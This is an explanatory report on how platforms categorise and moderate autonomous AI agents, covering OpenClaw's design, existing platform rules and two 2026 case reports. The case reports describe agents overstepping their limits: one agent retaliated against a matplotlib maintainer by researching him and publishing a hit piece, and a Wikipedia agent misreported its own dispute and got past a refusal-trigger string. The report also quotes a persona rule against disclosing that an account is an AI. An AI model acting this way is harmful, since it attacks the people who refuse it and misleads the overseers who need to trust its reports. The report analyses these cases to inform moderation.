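# Conduct Categories for Reporting and Moderating Autonomous AI Agents on Online Platforms

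## Background: how agents hold accounts and how platforms handle reports

Conduct categories are the types of prohibited behaviour, such as spam, harassment and impersonation, that an online platform uses to sort user reports and decide how to act on them. The staff who write and apply these rules call their field trust and safety; on smaller sites, volunteer moderators do the same work. Most categories date from when either a person or a simple, repetitive program ran each account. By 2026, free software had made it easy to run an account on which an AI system chooses what to post, whom to contact and how to answer a moderator, often without anyone approving each action. Existing categories may already cover much of what goes wrong on such accounts. Where they fall short depends on how the accounts are run and how a report's category affects what the platform does with it.

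### Agents, scripted bots and pasted text

An autonomous agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions online without a person approving each one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, found no standard definition. Leading companies also differ in emphasis, with OpenAI stressing the independent completion of tasks and Anthropic stressing a language model's control over its own steps and tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how customers use Anthropic's models, uses a broader definition, under which an agent is any AI system with tools that let it act. This includes an assistant that drafts a reply and waits for its user to click "send". The narrower definition given first is more useful for moderation because it identifies agents whose posts may go up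 without anyone having read them.

A scripted bot is an automated account that follows fixed rules rather than choosing its own steps. It might post a flood warning whenever a river gauge passes a certain height, or like every post that carries a given hashtag. Earlier computer scientists called this design a reactive agent, and Lassiter and Bent note that such a program can act only in situations that somebody considered beforehand. An agent built on a language model does not have this limit, so if a moderator removes its post and gives a reason, it can write a reply that nobody prepared in advance. Its operator, the person or organisation that set the agent running and can stop it, may not learn of the exchange until days later, if at all.

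Some people ask a chatbot for a comment, read it and paste it in. The text can match an agent's exactly, so wording alone can't distinguish the two cases. In this case a person, not an agent, chose the thread and decided the comment was worth posting.

### How an OpenClaw agent runs

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program for running a personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version under another name in November 2025, and the project reached version 2.0 in August 2026. The program runs on the operator's computer or a rented one and sends requests to a language model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

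OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects the model to messaging apps and to tools such as a browser or an email account. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the order of events in a single run. When a message comes in, the software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to open a page or send a message. The model cannot use tools by itself, so the software checks that the request has the right format, carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The software saves a transcript of the run.

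OpenClaw agents differ from one another largely in the contents of a folder of text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a file named AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the persona and its limits, and the software loads both at the start of every session. The model retains nothing between sessions ("You wake up fresh each session", according to the default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*), so the agent writes notes to a dated file each day and copies what is worth keeping into a long-term one. The developers recommend backing the folder up to a private online repository, from which an operator can set the agent up again on another machine. If a platform deletes the agent's account, the folder remains, including any notes on the dispute.

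A timer lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. The scheduler runs in the gateway, outside the model, and its jobs survive a restart, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. First setup creates one such job, which runs every 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* calls this job a "Proactive check"; earlier versions called the timer a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Automations* explains that an incoming email or a signal from another website can also start a run. A July 2026 copy of the default instructions suggested checking urgent email, the calendar, the weather and mentions on social media. An agent with those instructions can come across a stranger's criticism while its operator is busy elsewhere.

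OpenClaw's default instructions let an agent read files and search the web freely, but tell it to ask before sending emails, tweets or other public posts. The operator can delete this restriction, which is a line in a text file. *OpenLife* (2026), an artificial-life experiment built on OpenClaw, removed or inverted several defaults that discourage an agent from continuing on its own, including a clause against self-preservation and the habit of staying silent unless addressed.

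OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes looser arrangements. A standing order is a permanent instruction that fixes what the agent may do, what triggers it, which actions need approval and when it must stop and ask. In the document's social media sample, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days and then gives standing approval. One of the sample's content rules is "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". It is unknown how many operators have copied this rule, but an operator can end up with an agent account that passes for a person's by following the manual, without any particular ill will.

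An agent can use a platform through its operator's account or through a new one, which the operator may not expect. In the freeCodeCamp tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the operator links the agent to WhatsApp as they would a second device, so the agent writes from the operator's account. In February 2026, Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he had set his agent to explore platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and later found that it had opened a dating profile for him and was screening matches without his explicit direction.

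### Who is involved, and what each can see

The operator has the most complete view, because the instruction files and transcripts sit on a machine the operator controls. freeCodeCamp's tutorial suggests using an old desktop or a small rented server, as long as it stays on. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* used virtual machines rented from the cloud company Fly.io and a tool that starts an agent with a single command. An agent host, unlike a company that only rents out machines, runs agents for many operators and gives those agents tools such as email or a browser.

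The model provider computes the agent's answers but has a limited view of the agent's activity. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to group a customer's separate requests into one session and could not tell whether a person later reviewed an agent's output.

The platform sees the account's posts, their timing and the network address they come from. The moderator who decides the case sees only the part of this that the platform's tools display. Neither has the agent's instructions. The target, meaning the person the conduct is aimed at, may see only the message and a username. One such target was a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, whom an agent attacked in a blog post after he rejected its code.

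### Degrees of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. It names five levels, each after the role left to the user. The levels apply to a social media account roughly as follows.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and posts; the agent helps with wording on request |
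| 2 | Collaborator | Person and agent share the drafting, and the person can take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and drafts; the person gives feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for a login, a failure or an action that needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the person can read the logs and switch it off |

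In the five-level scale, an "operator" is someone who steers the work throughout. In the wider sense, an agent's operator is whoever set it running and can stop it, and may be at any of the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

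Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a strong model to get approval before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple work. The polish of a post is therefore poor evidence of how much freedom the agent had. They propose testing autonomy by running the agent on set tasks, first alone and then with increasing help from a user, until it succeeds. A platform can't run this test because it has no copy of the agent. An agent's autonomy level can also change with no outward sign. Under OpenClaw's sample standing order, for example, an account moves from level 4 to something close to level 5 on day 31.

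Even a person's approval of each action may mean little. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, its programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives as one reason that users had been approving 97% of the prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions that each included one prompt showing a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after clicking through 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

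Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers with no project of their own at stake may have clicked faster than working developers would. Most of the everyday prompts were probably harmless, too. When the agent proposed a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. Someone approving a public post under their own name might read it that carefully, at least for the first few dozen posts. Still, a platform that exempted every "human-approved" post from its rules on agents would probably exempt many that nobody had read.

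At the far end, an operator leaves an agent alone for weeks. An OpenClaw agent works through those weeks in short runs rather than one continuous run. The timer starts a new run about every half hour, each from the same files, so the operator has hundreds of chances to step in but is not required to check on the agent.

### From a report to an appeal

Mastodon is social network software that independent groups run on their own servers, each with its own moderators. Suppose a user on one of these servers gets a dozen insulting replies within an hour from an account she has never dealt with. She reports one of the replies and selects a reason, and the report goes into a queue. On a small server, a few volunteers may share a single queue, while a large platform keeps several and often lets software decide the clearest cases before anyone reviews them.

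A moderator opens the report and gathers the replies and what came before them, the account's other posts, its sign-up details, and any earlier reports against it. The moderator then looks for a rule that fits the conduct. If there is none, the moderator usually closes the report, however unpleasant the conduct was.

When a moderator decides to act against an account, Mastodon offers four sanctions. The moderator can mark all the account's media as sensitive, or freeze the account, which locks the owner out but leaves the posts in place. The moderator can also limit the account, which hides it from everyone except its followers unless somebody looks it up. The fourth option is to suspend the account, which removes everything from public view and erases the data unless a moderator reverses the decision within 30 days. By default, the software notifies the owner by email. The owner can appeal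 once, within 20 days, and the moderators decide the appeal. If the account is hosted on another server, the sanctions affect only the local copy.

Platforms assume that a person will read their notices and write any appeals. An agent with access to the mailbox can do both, and its operator may not see the notice or the appeal.

The option that the user picked at the start determines who reviews the case, what evidence they look for, which sanctions they can use and what the platform counts. If she chose spam, the dozen replies she reported would probably go to an automated filter that weighs volume and repetition, and would likely be removed. If she chose harassment, a person would read the exchange, ask whether it singles somebody out, and perhaps begin with a warning. If she chose impersonation, the decision would depend on proof of who owns the account, and changing the profile name might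 be enough. If an agent wrote the replies, a reviewer would have no reason under any of these options to ask whether anyone had approved them, or who could stop the agent from starting again. The platform would record one more case of spam or harassment, and nobody could later use its statistics to find out whether problems with agents were growing.

A proposed category for agents should therefore change at least one of the four. If reviewers would look at the same evidence and impose the same sanction as for harassment, a separate option mainly makes it easier for users to choose the wrong category. If only the counting would change, reviewers can add an internal tag without changing the menu.

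### Rules about actors, behaviour and content

Camille François, a researcher who studies online manipulation, proposed in 2019 to divide disinformation into actors, behaviour and content. Platform rules in general can be divided the same way. A content rule covers what a post says, such as an insult, regardless of who wrote it, and the evidence is the post itself. A behaviour rule covers a pattern of activity, such as a dozen replies in an hour or thirty accounts posting in coordination, which the platform can often prove from its own logs. An actor rule applies because of who is behind the account, such as someone the platform has already removed, and the evidence may be entirely outside the platform.

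Actor rules, which depend on who or what runs an account, are the hardest to apply to agents. An undisclosed agent can post politely and at a human pace, so the only possible offence is that an agent runs the account while other users believe a person does. Retaliation against someone who refused an agent is easier to handle because threats and insults are visible, and a moderator can often act on them without knowing what produced them. Ban evasion, which means returning under another account after removal, also depends on the actor, although it looks like behaviour, because opening an account breaks the rule only if the same actor has come back. "The same actor" has a plain meaning for a person, but for an agent it could mean the same operator, the same folder of files on a new machine, or the same model under new instructions. A platform has to choose among these meanings before it can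 enforce the rule.

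## Rule texts: what existing policies and abuse taxonomies cover

Platforms have regulated automated accounts for years, and much of the wording of their rules predates agents that anyone can run at home. X's *Authenticity* policy, which collects the social network's rules on spam, fake accounts and ban evasion, dates from April 2025, seven months before the first version of OpenClaw, one such agent. Much of the policy's text is older. In its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024, X said the policy merged existing rules without changing their language.

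Existing rules can apply to accounts run by autonomous AI agents. Whether a rule does depends mostly on what a moderator has to establish before using it, which differs a good deal between platforms.

### Accounts that must identify themselves

X's automation rules, in a version from May 2026, require anyone who runs an automated account to turn on an "Automated" label, state in the profile that the account is a bot and who operates it, and link it to an account that a person manages. The rules also prohibit "hiding bot identity." An account that posts AI-generated replies needs X's approval before launch. Once approved, it may reply only to users who engaged with it first, once per interaction, and must stop when someone tells it to.

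X also bans automation outside its official API, the channel it provides for other people's software, and can permanently suspend accounts that break this rule. An OpenClaw agent that posts through an ordinary browser therefore breaks the rules with its first post, even if the post is polite and the profile is honest. A moderator doesn't have to show that the operator meant to deceive anyone, only that software runs the account. That is hard to show when the agent is unlabelled and posts at a human pace.

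Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, requires permission in advance. A group of experienced volunteers approves each task separately, usually after a supervised trial. The bot needs its own account, with a name that makes the automation obvious and a user page that identifies the operator. The operator must repair any damage the bot causes. Any administrator can block unapproved automation immediately.

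Wikipedia's bot policy was written with scripted bots in mind. It bars unsupervised bots, with rare exceptions, from making "context-sensitive changes" such as correcting grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which the correction would be wrong. Most of what a language-model agent would do on Wikipedia is context-sensitive in this sense. The policy also tells operators not to use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so an agent that argues its case with a moderator already violates the policy.

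In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor applied the approval rule to an AI agent, TomWikiAssist, and blocked it, although its user page stated that an AI operated the account, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* quotes a blog post in which the agent acknowledged that it had not filed for approval, which the rule requires even of agents that disclose what they are. Wikipedia's editors also adopted a content rule that month. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors may no longer put text generated by a language model into articles, though they may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. The rule covers both a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and an agent that writes one.

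GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code, has looser rules. Its terms, in force since 27 April 2026, require a human to create every account but permit "machine accounts" for automated tasks. An individual sets up the machine account, accepts the terms on its behalf and is responsible for what it does. The clause doesn't require the account to be labelled as automated, so an agent using an account that a person registered can comply even if every other user takes it for a human. If the agent registered the account itself, the account breaks the terms from the start, but nothing in its later comments would reveal this.

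Meta's *Account Integrity* policy, in a copy from August 2026, treats automation mainly as a reason to request more information about an account. Meta may do so when someone creates or uses the account through scripts, unless the scripts run through an authorised route.

### Hostility toward someone who refused

Rules on harassment mostly apply regardless of who or what wrote the message. GitHub prohibits targeted personal attacks, pile-ons and following another user around the platform in an intimidating way. However, it does not necessarily count criticism of projects, public figures or topics of public interest as harassment, which makes some cases hard to judge. For example, an agent whose code a volunteer has rejected might publish a post that attacks the volunteer's motives and also complains about how the project treats contributors. A reviewer would have to decide whether the post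 is mainly a personal attack or mainly criticism of the project, just as they would if a human had written it.

Hostility can also involve misusing the platform's own systems. X prohibits filing duplicate or false reports in large numbers, whether by hand or with software. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids using fake accounts to misuse its reporting systems to harass, intimidate or silence others. Meta may also disable an account that someone created to contact a user who had blocked their earlier account. This rule comes closer than any of the harassment rules to describing an agent that persists after a user refuses contact.

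None of these rules makes the earlier refusal part of the offence, so a reviewer who sees only the reported message has no reason to look for the rejected code or declined request that came before it. An explanation of the agent's behaviour would probably start with that evidence. The omission may not matter much for the sanction, since the message is insulting whatever preceded it.

Model providers also restrict how customers use agents. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists examples of prohibited uses, including coordinating harassment campaigns across several platforms or accounts, bulk-reporting people or content through abuse systems, and creating or managing multiple accounts to evade detection or get around a platform's safeguards. The list doesn't mention single hostile posts, but the company describes it as non-exhaustive, so they may still be prohibited.

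Anthropic's rules bind its customers rather than a platform's users. Anthropic can act against a customer, but an operator who loses access can use the same folder of instructions with another company's model. Every example in its rules also describes something a customer uses an agent to do. If an agent picked its own target while its operator was asleep, it is unclear whether the operator used it for harassment or only failed to prevent the harassment.

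### Return after removal

X's ban-evasion rule covers new accounts, repurposed old ones, imitations of the suspended account and "having someone else operate an account on your behalf". The last could describe an AI agent, if an agent counts as "someone". X has little need to settle that question, because it reserves the right to suspend any account it believes is operated by the same "account holder or entity".

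Meta likewise may disable accounts with the same owner as a disabled one and, separately, accounts created or repurposed to evade a removal. The distinction is useful when an agent loses its account and opens another without telling its operator. It would be hard to prove that anyone meant to evade the ban, but under the ownership rule Meta only needs to link both accounts to one person. GitHub prohibits alternative accounts made "specifically to evade moderation action", so its moderators have to establish a purpose. GitHub lists this rule under harassment and applies it to evading bans imposed by ordinary users as well as by staff.

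In practice, these platforms mostly use the operator to decide what counts as "the same actor". Wikipedia's policy is the most explicit, since it treats a bot's account as an alternative account of the person who runs it. Moving the agent's files to a new machine or switching its model therefore doesn't make it a new actor. But if a stranger copies a banned agent's instructions and notes and restarts it, the agent may resume the old quarrel under an owner who has never broken a rule. Meta could still compare the content of the two accounts, which its policy mentions alongside ownership, but the policy joins the two with "and", so similar content alone may not be enough.

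### Many accounts acting together

Meta defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of inauthentic accounts or pages "controlled by the same individual or individuals", with the goal of deceiving Meta or its users or of evading enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the sophisticated form, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Meta no longer requires that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so the rule can now cover a campaign to sell something or pursue a private grudge. Meta states that it needs additional information or context to enforce this part of the policy, so a user's report can prompt an investigation but is rarely enough to establish a violation.

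One operator with fifty agents posing as fifty people fits the definition well. Suppose instead that 200 strangers each ask an agent to find a software project and contribute something useful, and over one weekend all 200 agents send nearly the same correction to the same small project. This parallel agent activity leaves the maintainers with an unmanageable queue, but it involves no common controller and perhaps no deception. X's rule on similar content concerns someone "operating multiple accounts", and each operator here has only one.

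Rules on volume don't help much either. GitHub prohibits "automated excessive bulk activity", but each account has sent only one contribution. A broader clause covers activity that significantly or repeatedly disrupts other users' experience. GitHub could perhaps stretch this clause to cover the whole weekend's contributions, but it would then have to explain to each owner why one harmless correction was a violation.

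The table summarises existing rules on the four main behaviours. The third column shows the options people have when reporting, which can be much less specific than the rule a moderator later applies.

| Behaviour | Rules that apply | Can a user select it? | What a moderator must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed autonomy | X's label and disclosure rules; Wikipedia's bot policy; in part, GitHub's ban on automated sign-ups | Not by name; X takes reports of inauthentic accounts generally | That software runs the account without the required label or approval; on GitHub, that no human created it |
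| Retaliation | GitHub's harassment rule; X's and Meta's rules on abusive reporting | Usually as harassment, with no mention of a refusal | A hostile act against a particular person, or a pattern of abusive reports |
| Ban evasion | X's and Meta's account rules; GitHub's harassment rule | On X, within reports of inauthentic accounts; on GitHub, as harassment | A common owner or operator; on GitHub, also the purpose of evading moderation |
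| Coordinated agent activity | Meta's inauthentic behaviour policy; X's multiple-account rule; GitHub's bulk-activity rule | Usually as spam or inauthentic behaviour | Common control and deception at Meta; duplicated or manipulative use of several accounts on X; excessive volume on GitHub |

Wikipedia has no comparable menu, and editors raise problems on discussion pages. Mastodon's report form lets a user pick from the server's own list of rules. If a server adopted a rule against hidden agents, the rule would appear as a report option without any change to the software.

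### Intent, and the person behind the account

Many of these rules depend on intent. X prohibits misleading profiles made "for the purpose of deceiving others", and Meta's definition requires a goal of deception or evasion. Hachyderm's *A Minute from the Moderators*, a July 2025 notice from the volunteers who run a Mastodon server, defines inauthentic activity as "any activity that intends to mislead".

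Moderators infer a human user's intent from the account's conduct. Someone who uses a stolen photograph and a false biography to ask for money presumably means to deceive. This inference is less reliable for an agent, because its conduct may not reflect anything the operator wanted. An operator who copied OpenClaw's sample instruction never to identify as AI in public chose concealment. Another operator may have written nothing on the subject, and the agent talked like the people around it. The two accounts look the same to their readers and to the platform.

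Even if moderators obtained an agent's transcript and found a plan to hide from them, they would still have to decide whether a sentence produced by a model counts as anybody's intention. Rules that don't depend on intent, such as X's label requirement and Wikipedia's approval process, seem much easier to apply. An operator violates them by failing to carry out a duty, and the reason for the failure affects only the size of the sanction.

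Existing policies deal better with responsibility than with proof. GitHub holds the owner of a machine account responsible for its actions even when several people direct it, and X tells users that they are ultimately responsible for any application they authorise. An operator therefore cannot avoid responsibility for a violation by blaming the agent. But these clauses only establish who is responsible once someone has found a violation. They do not make it a violation to leave an agent undisclosed, and they do not help a moderator determine whether an agent is present.

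Hachyderm's moderators ran into that last problem during a wave of spam sign-ups. They wrote that bots used to look like bots, but more and more applicants seemed to be using automation to produce plausible reasons for joining. They suspected AI text generators in many cases, but noted that a simple script could do the same. When they suspect an applicant, they may approve the account and immediately freeze or suspend it, because the owner can appeal a suspension, while a rejected application is final. This may well confuse applicants, but it gives a wrongly suspected human a way back, which is important when the evidence is this weak.

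### Industry taxonomies and the European database

Taxonomies that span many platforms have the same orientation. The Trust and Safety Professional Association, a membership body for people in the field, teaches a curriculum that places harassment under user safety, spam and inauthentic behaviour under scaled abuse, and impersonation under deceptive and fraudulent behaviour. An agent that floods a forum fits under scaled abuse, but one that spends a month in quiet conversation under a human name has no obvious category unless it is also defrauding someone. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies, published a glossary in 2023 to give the industry a common vocabulary, but each company still sets its own rules and sanctions.

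The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove content or restrict an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to a public database. They file each statement under a category, such as scams and fraud, violence or protection of minors, and can add keywords, including one for inauthentic accounts.

The database records whether the platform used software to detect the content and whether it used software to make the decision, but has no field for whether software ran the account. A platform that removed a thousand undisclosed agents could file them under fraud or under a general breach of its terms, and a researcher could recover the number only if the platform had mentioned agents in the free-text explanation.

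### A taxonomy built from complaints

Experts wrote all of these lists. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead derived categories from people's complaints. They ran a language model over 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, kept about 575,000 that described harm or distress from AI, and had the model group the complaints into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. A post could fall into several categories.

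The subcategory "Runaway Autonomous Agent Actions and Infinite Loops" has 8,933 posts, or about 1.6% of the collection. Complaints about wrongful moderation are more common, with 24,513 posts about false positives and over-censorship, 19,690 about wrongful bans, and 22,796 about having no human to appeal to. These counts measure how often people post about each problem, so they don't establish that mistaken enforcement is already a bigger problem than misbehaving agents.

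The definitions don't support that reading. Most of the runaway-agent posts describe harm to the agent's own user, such as a person whose agent deleted their entire home directory, rather than to a stranger, such as someone insulted by another person's agent. The moderation counts are also broader than they sound, since they include chatbots that refuse harmless prompts and AI services that lock out paying customers, as well as social platforms that ban innocent people.

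The method would have missed many people targeted by agents. Rowe and colleagues excluded posts about "bots" that did not explicitly mention an AI capability, and someone who believes a hostile account is human has no reason to mention AI. The filter was also designed to be lenient, and when the researchers checked 50 accepted posts, they agreed with it on 70%. I therefore would not read much into the absence of subcategories for retaliation or ban evasion by agents. The counts do show that many people complain about wrongful bans unprompted, which is a reason to be careful about giving moderators another ground for banning someone.

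### Whether rules about behaviour are enough

A sceptic could argue that platforms should ignore whether an agent runs an account, because they can punish spam, harassment or flooding whoever or whatever is responsible. Wikipedia's policy offers good support for this view, since it allows administrators to treat very fast semi-automated editing as bot editing even when a person makes every edit. An administrator who sees hundreds of careless changes in an hour can stop them first and find out about the author later.

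Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that the chat network's staff considered OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent program, already forbidden under a combination of existing policies. Bots may not join a channel without permission from the people who run it, and staff may ban software that is prone to breaking this rule through misconfiguration. Under another policy, staff should assume that a language model may take any action its surrounding software allows, so they need not wait for a particular agent to misbehave.

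The agents kept arriving despite the policy, and emails from several of their operators suggested they thought it didn't apply to their software. This only partly counts against the sceptic. The rule did cover the conduct, and the staff's first remedy was to clarify their FAQ, which is much less work than adding a new category. But an operator who has given an assistant a name and a personality may not think of it as a "bot", and so may overlook a rule that uses the word.

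Libera.Chat also had an advantage that other platforms lack, because joining a channel is visible and permission is easy to check. The operators who emailed had also identified themselves. An agent that joined under an ordinary nickname and behaved like a regular participant would be much harder to find, and its operator would have no reason to email.

The sceptic's case seems to me mostly right for retaliation, as far as the wording goes. It is weaker for parallel activity, where each account's share is innocent and the harm comes from the total. It fails for undisclosed autonomy, where there may be no other misconduct to punish. X can catch some of these accounts through side effects such as browser automation or uninvited replies. To catch the rest by behaviour alone, a platform would have to penalise traits that hidden agents share with ordinary newcomers, such as a recent account, a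 short history or a bland explanation for joining. Hachyderm's moderators already ask applicants to write at least a full sentence, because a one-word answer doesn't help them tell a person from a bot, and many people would give one.

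## Case reports: agents that retaliate when refused

Retaliation is hostile action by an agent against someone who refused, blocked or sanctioned it. Two disputes from early 2026 are publicly documented in detail. In February, an agent attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, and in March, another complained publicly about the Wikipedia editors who had blocked it. Both agents ran on OpenClaw, and neither was hiding that it was an AI by the time the dispute began.

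### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a plotting library for the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. After a surge of poor contributions written with AI, its volunteer maintainers required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each new contribution. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, had written up a small possible speed improvement and labelled it a "good first issue", a task set aside for beginners. He explains in his series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the write-up took longer than making the change would have, but the point was to give a newcomer something to learn on.

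Around 11 February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which signed itself MJ Rathbun, submitted the change. The agent had edited three files and measured a 36% fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It logged what followed on its blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Shambaugh closed the submission with a note that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

The agent then used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and search his past contributions. The log lists these commands under the comment "Research the target". The search turned up at least seven accepted performance improvements, including one with a 25% speedup, and the agent compared these with its own submission to accuse him of hypocrisy. The log's "Counterattack" section records that the agent wrote a blog post, published it and linked to it from the closed submission. The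 first link was broken, so the agent deleted that comment and posted a corrected one.

The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It claimed that Shambaugh had acted out of insecurity and was protecting a "little fiefdom". In his first account, Shambaugh added that the agent had searched the wider internet for personal information and presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces that account in full.

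The log ends with the agent's plans to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document further incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". Appealing to the other maintainers would have been a normal way to contest the decision, but the agent listed it as something to consider after publishing the attack.

The agent later apologised in the thread and in a new blog post, but left the original post online and kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers locked the thread, which ended the argument there but did not affect the blog. They also concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code regardless of who wrote it.

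### What the operator said, and what remains inference

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything it did.

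The operator had told the agent to act as an "autonomous scientific coder" by finding bugs in science-related projects, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own checks for mentions and replies, and to blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

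The operator also shared the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file included instructions not to stand down when right, to push back against bullying by humans or AI, and to "champion free speech". It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. The attack arguably broke the rule against being an "asshole", so having that rule in the file was not enough to prevent it.

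The evidence for the different parts of this story varies a good deal in strength.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The account attacked Shambaugh after his refusal and linked to the attack from the thread | The posts and comments themselves | Documented |
| Software researched and wrote the attack | Speed, writing style and round-the-clock activity | Strong inference |
| Nobody ordered or approved it | An anonymous operator's statement and a confused comment from the agent | Unverified |
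| The persona file led to it | The file's wording, and nearly identical copies from agent and operator | Plausible but untested |

Shambaugh found from GitHub's public records that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence against a human posing as an agent, but much weaker evidence that nobody gave the agent an order, since an operator would need only a minute to send it a message during the run.

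The agent commented that its operator's instruction not to waste time arguing came only after the incident. This supports the operator's version, but the agent also seemed to describe itself as its own deployer in that comment, and Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were a troll. However, the operator is anonymous, kept the agent running for those six days and published no private logs. The estimates are the judgement of one careful person who was also the target, but the ranking of the three possibilities seems right.

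Even within the 75%, the operator's share of the blame is unclear. Some lines in the persona file contain spelling mistakes that look human. Others look like AI writing, and the file invited the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. The agent may therefore have written part of the persona that made a fight more likely. Shambaugh suspected that the operator wrote a few combative lines, the agent made some edits, and the operator supervised it very little.

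### The Wikipedia case

TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated. The agent then disclosed that it ran on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw. Its first public reaction was mild. In *Being Flagged*, a post on its blog under the name tom-assistant (2026), it called the reviewing editor's suspicion correct as a default.

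The Wikipedian reports that an editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude refuse to continue. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account for running without approval. A few days later, the blocking editor asked about the agent's purpose on the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator. When an editor posted the string again, it had no effect.

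The agent responded with a section on "Conduct concerns" that accused the editor of using a slur ("clanker", a derogatory word for robots), of harassing it with the string, and of attacking a private individual by asking who its operator was. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. The account then lost access to its talk page as well.

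The agent's blog post about the dispute, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026), is dated 12 March. In it, the agent names two of the editors by username and describes one as hostile, but calls the block fair and concedes that that editor had asked a reasonable question. According to Gizmodo, the agent also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the string.

This was milder than the attack on Shambaugh. In its talk-page complaint, the agent cited Wikipedia's rules and asked for a process that human editors use all the time. It came closest to retaliation when it accused the editor of misconduct for trying to stop it, since it had no permission to be there. Moderators could reasonably disagree about whether to call the complaint hostile action or a badly judged appeal.

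The agent's account of its own case is also unreliable. Its post left out the conduct complaint and stated that the string did not affect it, although the account had gone quiet the first time. The editor it had accused searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo quotes the agent as claiming it edited "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian's timeline allows for less than one week.

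The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of a financial firm and spoke to reporters under his own name. He called the ban an overreaction and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he also told the journalism site Nieman Lab that Wikipedia's community had its head in the sand about AI.

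His possible suggestion and the blog's own publishing rule both make the post weak evidence of an agent acting alone. *Tom's Blog* (tom-assistant), the public folder behind the site, says each draft must wait 24 to 48 hours and be reviewed by Jacobs before it goes up. The rule is meant to prevent "reactive posting" and cites the matplotlib case as the reason. If the agent followed it, a person had read and approved the complaint about the editors. But the dates leave little room for a two-day wait, so the agent may have skipped the rule.

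### How the cases compare with ordinary harassment

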